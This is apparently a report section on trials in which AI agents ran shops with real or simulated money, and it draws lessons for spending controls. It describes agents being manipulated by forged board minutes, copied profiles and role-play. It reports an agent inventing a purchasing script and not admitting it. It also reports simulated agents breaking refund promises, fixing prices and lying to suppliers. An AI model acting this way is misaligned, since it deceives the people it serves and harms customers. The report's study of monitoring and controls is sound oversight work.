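A company may want to raise its threshold because the reviewer has refused no requests for months. That could mean the agent is trustworthy or the reviewer has stopped reading. The company can test which is more likely by adding a few obviously improper requests to the queue, much as the Claude Code experiment did. If the reviewer approves most of them, raising the threshold would remove little protection, and the company has already been relying on the spending limit.

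## What AI agents have done when given money

In a few trials, companies have let AI agents choose what a real shop buys, usually with a person completing each payment. Anthropic ran the best-documented ones with Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts agents in charge of small businesses and studies what goes wrong. The agents lost money through their own mistakes and because customers talked them into bad deals. None of the trials described here shows an agent deliberately diverting money from a card budget for its own ends. But in most of them the agent could not make payments itself, so they are a weak test of whether an agent would divert money.

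### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first trial, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, ran for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. An agent named Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to make a profit from a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and also restocked the shop, so its staff could have stopped any order.

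Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many of them and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It offered Anthropic's employees 25 percent off even though they were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

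For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. This could look like theft in the shop's books, because customers who followed the instructions would have paid someone other than the shop. Anthropic treats it as a hallucination, a false detail that a model presents as fact. A spending limit doesn't cover incoming money, so a company should itself choose the account that customers pay into.

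### A manager built on the same model

Claudius did better in the second phase, reported in December 2025 (Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025)). Claudius now ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for its stock, and could compare suppliers with a web browser. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would have to ask a person before buying anything. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting them.

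A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Seymour approved about 89 percent of requests for lenient treatment of customers, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This supports treating two copies of one model as one agent when a company separates duties, although the fault they shared here was generosity to customers.

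The two agents also nearly agreed to an illegal contract. An engineer asked Claudius about agreeing now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour proposed terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the engineer the difference if the market price was higher. Neither agent identified the problem until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. If the price had doubled, the shop would have owed $260. A card issuer could not have blocked the agreement, because making it involved no card payment.

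### Store credit, MacBooks and an invented shopping tool

An agent can promise far more than it spends. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a "happy hour" during which one of the agents sold everything for a dollar, including special orders, and offered $50 of store credit for $1. One customer arranged to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Another asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added it to the bill for a dollar.

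After someone questioned the finances, the agent estimated that it had promised goods costing $493,345 in return for $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled the orders. The estimate may be badly wrong, but it is about 35 times what all seven machines had sold. A card limit would have stopped the agent from buying the goods, but the company would still have had to deal with the customers. Few courts would probably enforce a promise to sell a truck for one dollar, but a company could find it harder to get out of an ordinary-looking order that its agent had placed on credit.

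In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it couldn't tell the copied profile from the real one. Nobody lost money, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

An agent running on GPT-5 claimed that it made purchases with a script that logged in to the company's Amazon account, filled the cart and left the last click to a person, but no such script existed. When an Andon Labs founder challenged it, the agent gave a name and a list of inputs for the script, and it never admitted the invention, even after he threatened to shut it down. Andon Labs believes that agents invent such things to please customers. Whatever the cause, a company shouldn't rely on an agent's description of its payment controls.

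### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern describes three weeks with Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the newsroom and started with $1,000. The first version needed a person's approval for each purchase, but the second could place orders of up to $80 without approval.

At first only a few colleagues could message Claudius, and it flatly refused to order a PlayStation 5. Stern then let in nearly 70 journalists. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, Claudius arranged to buy a live fish, some wine and, for "marketing purposes", a PlayStation, and it gave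 them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

Purchases required human approval at the time, so someone must have approved the PlayStation. This is weak evidence about ordinary approvers, since Anthropic had invited the newsroom to test the agent and the staff were enjoying themselves. It's also unclear whether the $1,000 balance worked as a cap. If "in the red" means that the balance fell more than $1,000 below zero, the cap failed. The phrase could also mean the total loss since the start, in which case Claudius had lost about everything it was given and the cap may have held.

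Seymour Cash joined Claudius in the second version, and for a while the two refused special requests. Then a journalist posted forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius initially called them a likely fraud, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed the minutes further, Seymour accepted them, and everything was free again.

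The $80 threshold didn't affect this loss, because Claudius was giving away stock it had already bought. A cap on total spending helps indirectly by limiting how much stock an agent has to give away. With no sales coming in, $1,000 would buy at most $1,000 of stock, whether Claudius placed one approved order or 13 small ones. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic and Andon Labs suspect that the long conversations overloaded the model's working memory. The model also had fewer safeguards than the version Anthropic sells.

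### A shop with a company card

In 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on a Claude model, chose the stock, set prices and hired two employees, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

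SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes the $100,000 limit as one of Luna's instructions, along with making a profit. If the card itself had a higher limit, or none, a misaligned agent could have spent more than that before anyone reacted. Andon Labs did keep people involved in some commitments. Its founders helped with the permits and the lease, which alone commits the company to $270,000.

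Luna's known purchasing mistakes were ordinary ones. The best known is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The Ukrainian site BZH, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, put the shop's loss at about $13,000 in April and said Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. The rent accounts for half of that. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) still described the shop as "losing money fast". The founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, so its losses are poor evidence that Luna spent badly.

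Luna found painters and other contractors on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. A misaligned agent could presumably hire someone in the same way to receive parcels or run an errand, if its card allowed the payment. Luna also applied for credit. A loan would give an agent money that no card limit covers, so a company should reserve borrowing for people.

Andon Labs has since given another agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full operating authority over a café in Stockholm (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that the agent does well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. Mistakes like the candle order may therefore become more common as an agent takes on more tasks.

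### Dishonesty in a simulated business

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation that uses no real money. In the second edition, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

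Scores have risen quickly but remain far below the human estimate. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 at $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 at $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, or 18 percent of the human estimate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents this as the top result in a contest between vending machines run by different models. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won that contest, so the $11,182 may come from the version in which each model runs alone.

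The higher scores came with worse conduct. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. It also formed a cartel to fix prices, according to Futurism. Opus 5 made up rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could break US competition law but later proposed similar deals.

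Across six runs of the contest, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. The difference is about $108 a run, or 1 percent of the $11,182 balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

The agents used means that most companies wouldn't accept, but they didn't divert money. They kept it in the business and pursued the goal they had been given, which was to make money. A real company could face fines or lawsuits for using such means, which a card limit wouldn't prevent.

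Some models seem to ignore a rule when they expect no penalty, which is a reason to rely on limits enforced by the card issuer rather than on instructions to the model. Behavior differs between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behavior in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, better behavior in Opus 4.8, and worse behavior again in Fable 5. A model may treat a simulated shop as a game in which bluffing is fair, so it might be more honest with real customers.

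### What caused each loss and what stopped it

| Case | Main cause | What stopped or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Error | Neither a cap nor a person |
| Onion contract | Error | An employee's warning |
| Happy-hour credit | Error, which customers exploited | The agent asked for help and canceled orders |
| MacBooks for $5 | Manipulation | A person controlled the final purchase |
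| PlayStation and free goods in the newsroom | Manipulation | The amount of stock, and the return of the PlayStation |
| Too many candles | Error | Neither, though the $100,000 budget limited the possible loss |
| Withheld refunds in Vending-Bench | The assigned goal, pursued dishonestly | Nothing, but the customers were simulated |

Card limits prevented none of these losses. People prevented the potentially largest ones, usually before any money moved. The trials therefore support human control of payment more than caps, but mainly because few of the agents had a card that could be capped.

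These cases also include no clear example of an agent buying something its principal had forbidden. The PlayStation purchase comes closest, since Claudius had ruled it out, but a person had to approve it. In Anthropic's office, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, which it had no authority to do, and withdrew the offer when a colleague objected. Complaints and card disputes from people who use shopping agents would be better evidence on unauthorized purchases, though a disputed charge may not show whether the agent misread or ignored its instructions.

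### How much the absence of diversion shows

Andon Labs looked for hidden aims in its agents. It asked them every day to reflect on their goals, and it read notes that it had told them were private. Its staff monitored almost every customer conversation, and other AI models scanned the agents' output for misconduct. By August 2025, it had seen agents seek more customers and new markets, as a growing business would, but had never seen them seek more power than the business needed. Andon Labs exists to expose problems like diversion, so it would probably have reported any it found.

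Seven machines are a small sample, however. If one in five deployments involved diversion, a group of seven would still have none about 21 percent of the time. The agents also had little opportunity to divert anything. They mostly bought snacks and novelties, people handled the payments and deliveries, and customers tried to trick them several times a day. An agent with aims of its own might have seen nothing worth taking, or expected someone to catch it. The mining reported during ROME's training, whatever caused it, happened where an agent had direct access to computing resources.

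A more direct trial would give an agent routine purchasing work and a live card with a low cap. The card would also work at a seller of computing power, which the agent wouldn't need for the work. The researchers would stay out of the agent's sight and compare every charge with what the work required. If 300 separate runs produced no diversion, the diversion rate for that model in that setting would probably be below 1 percent. With a $100 cap on each card, the trial would put about $30,000 at risk.
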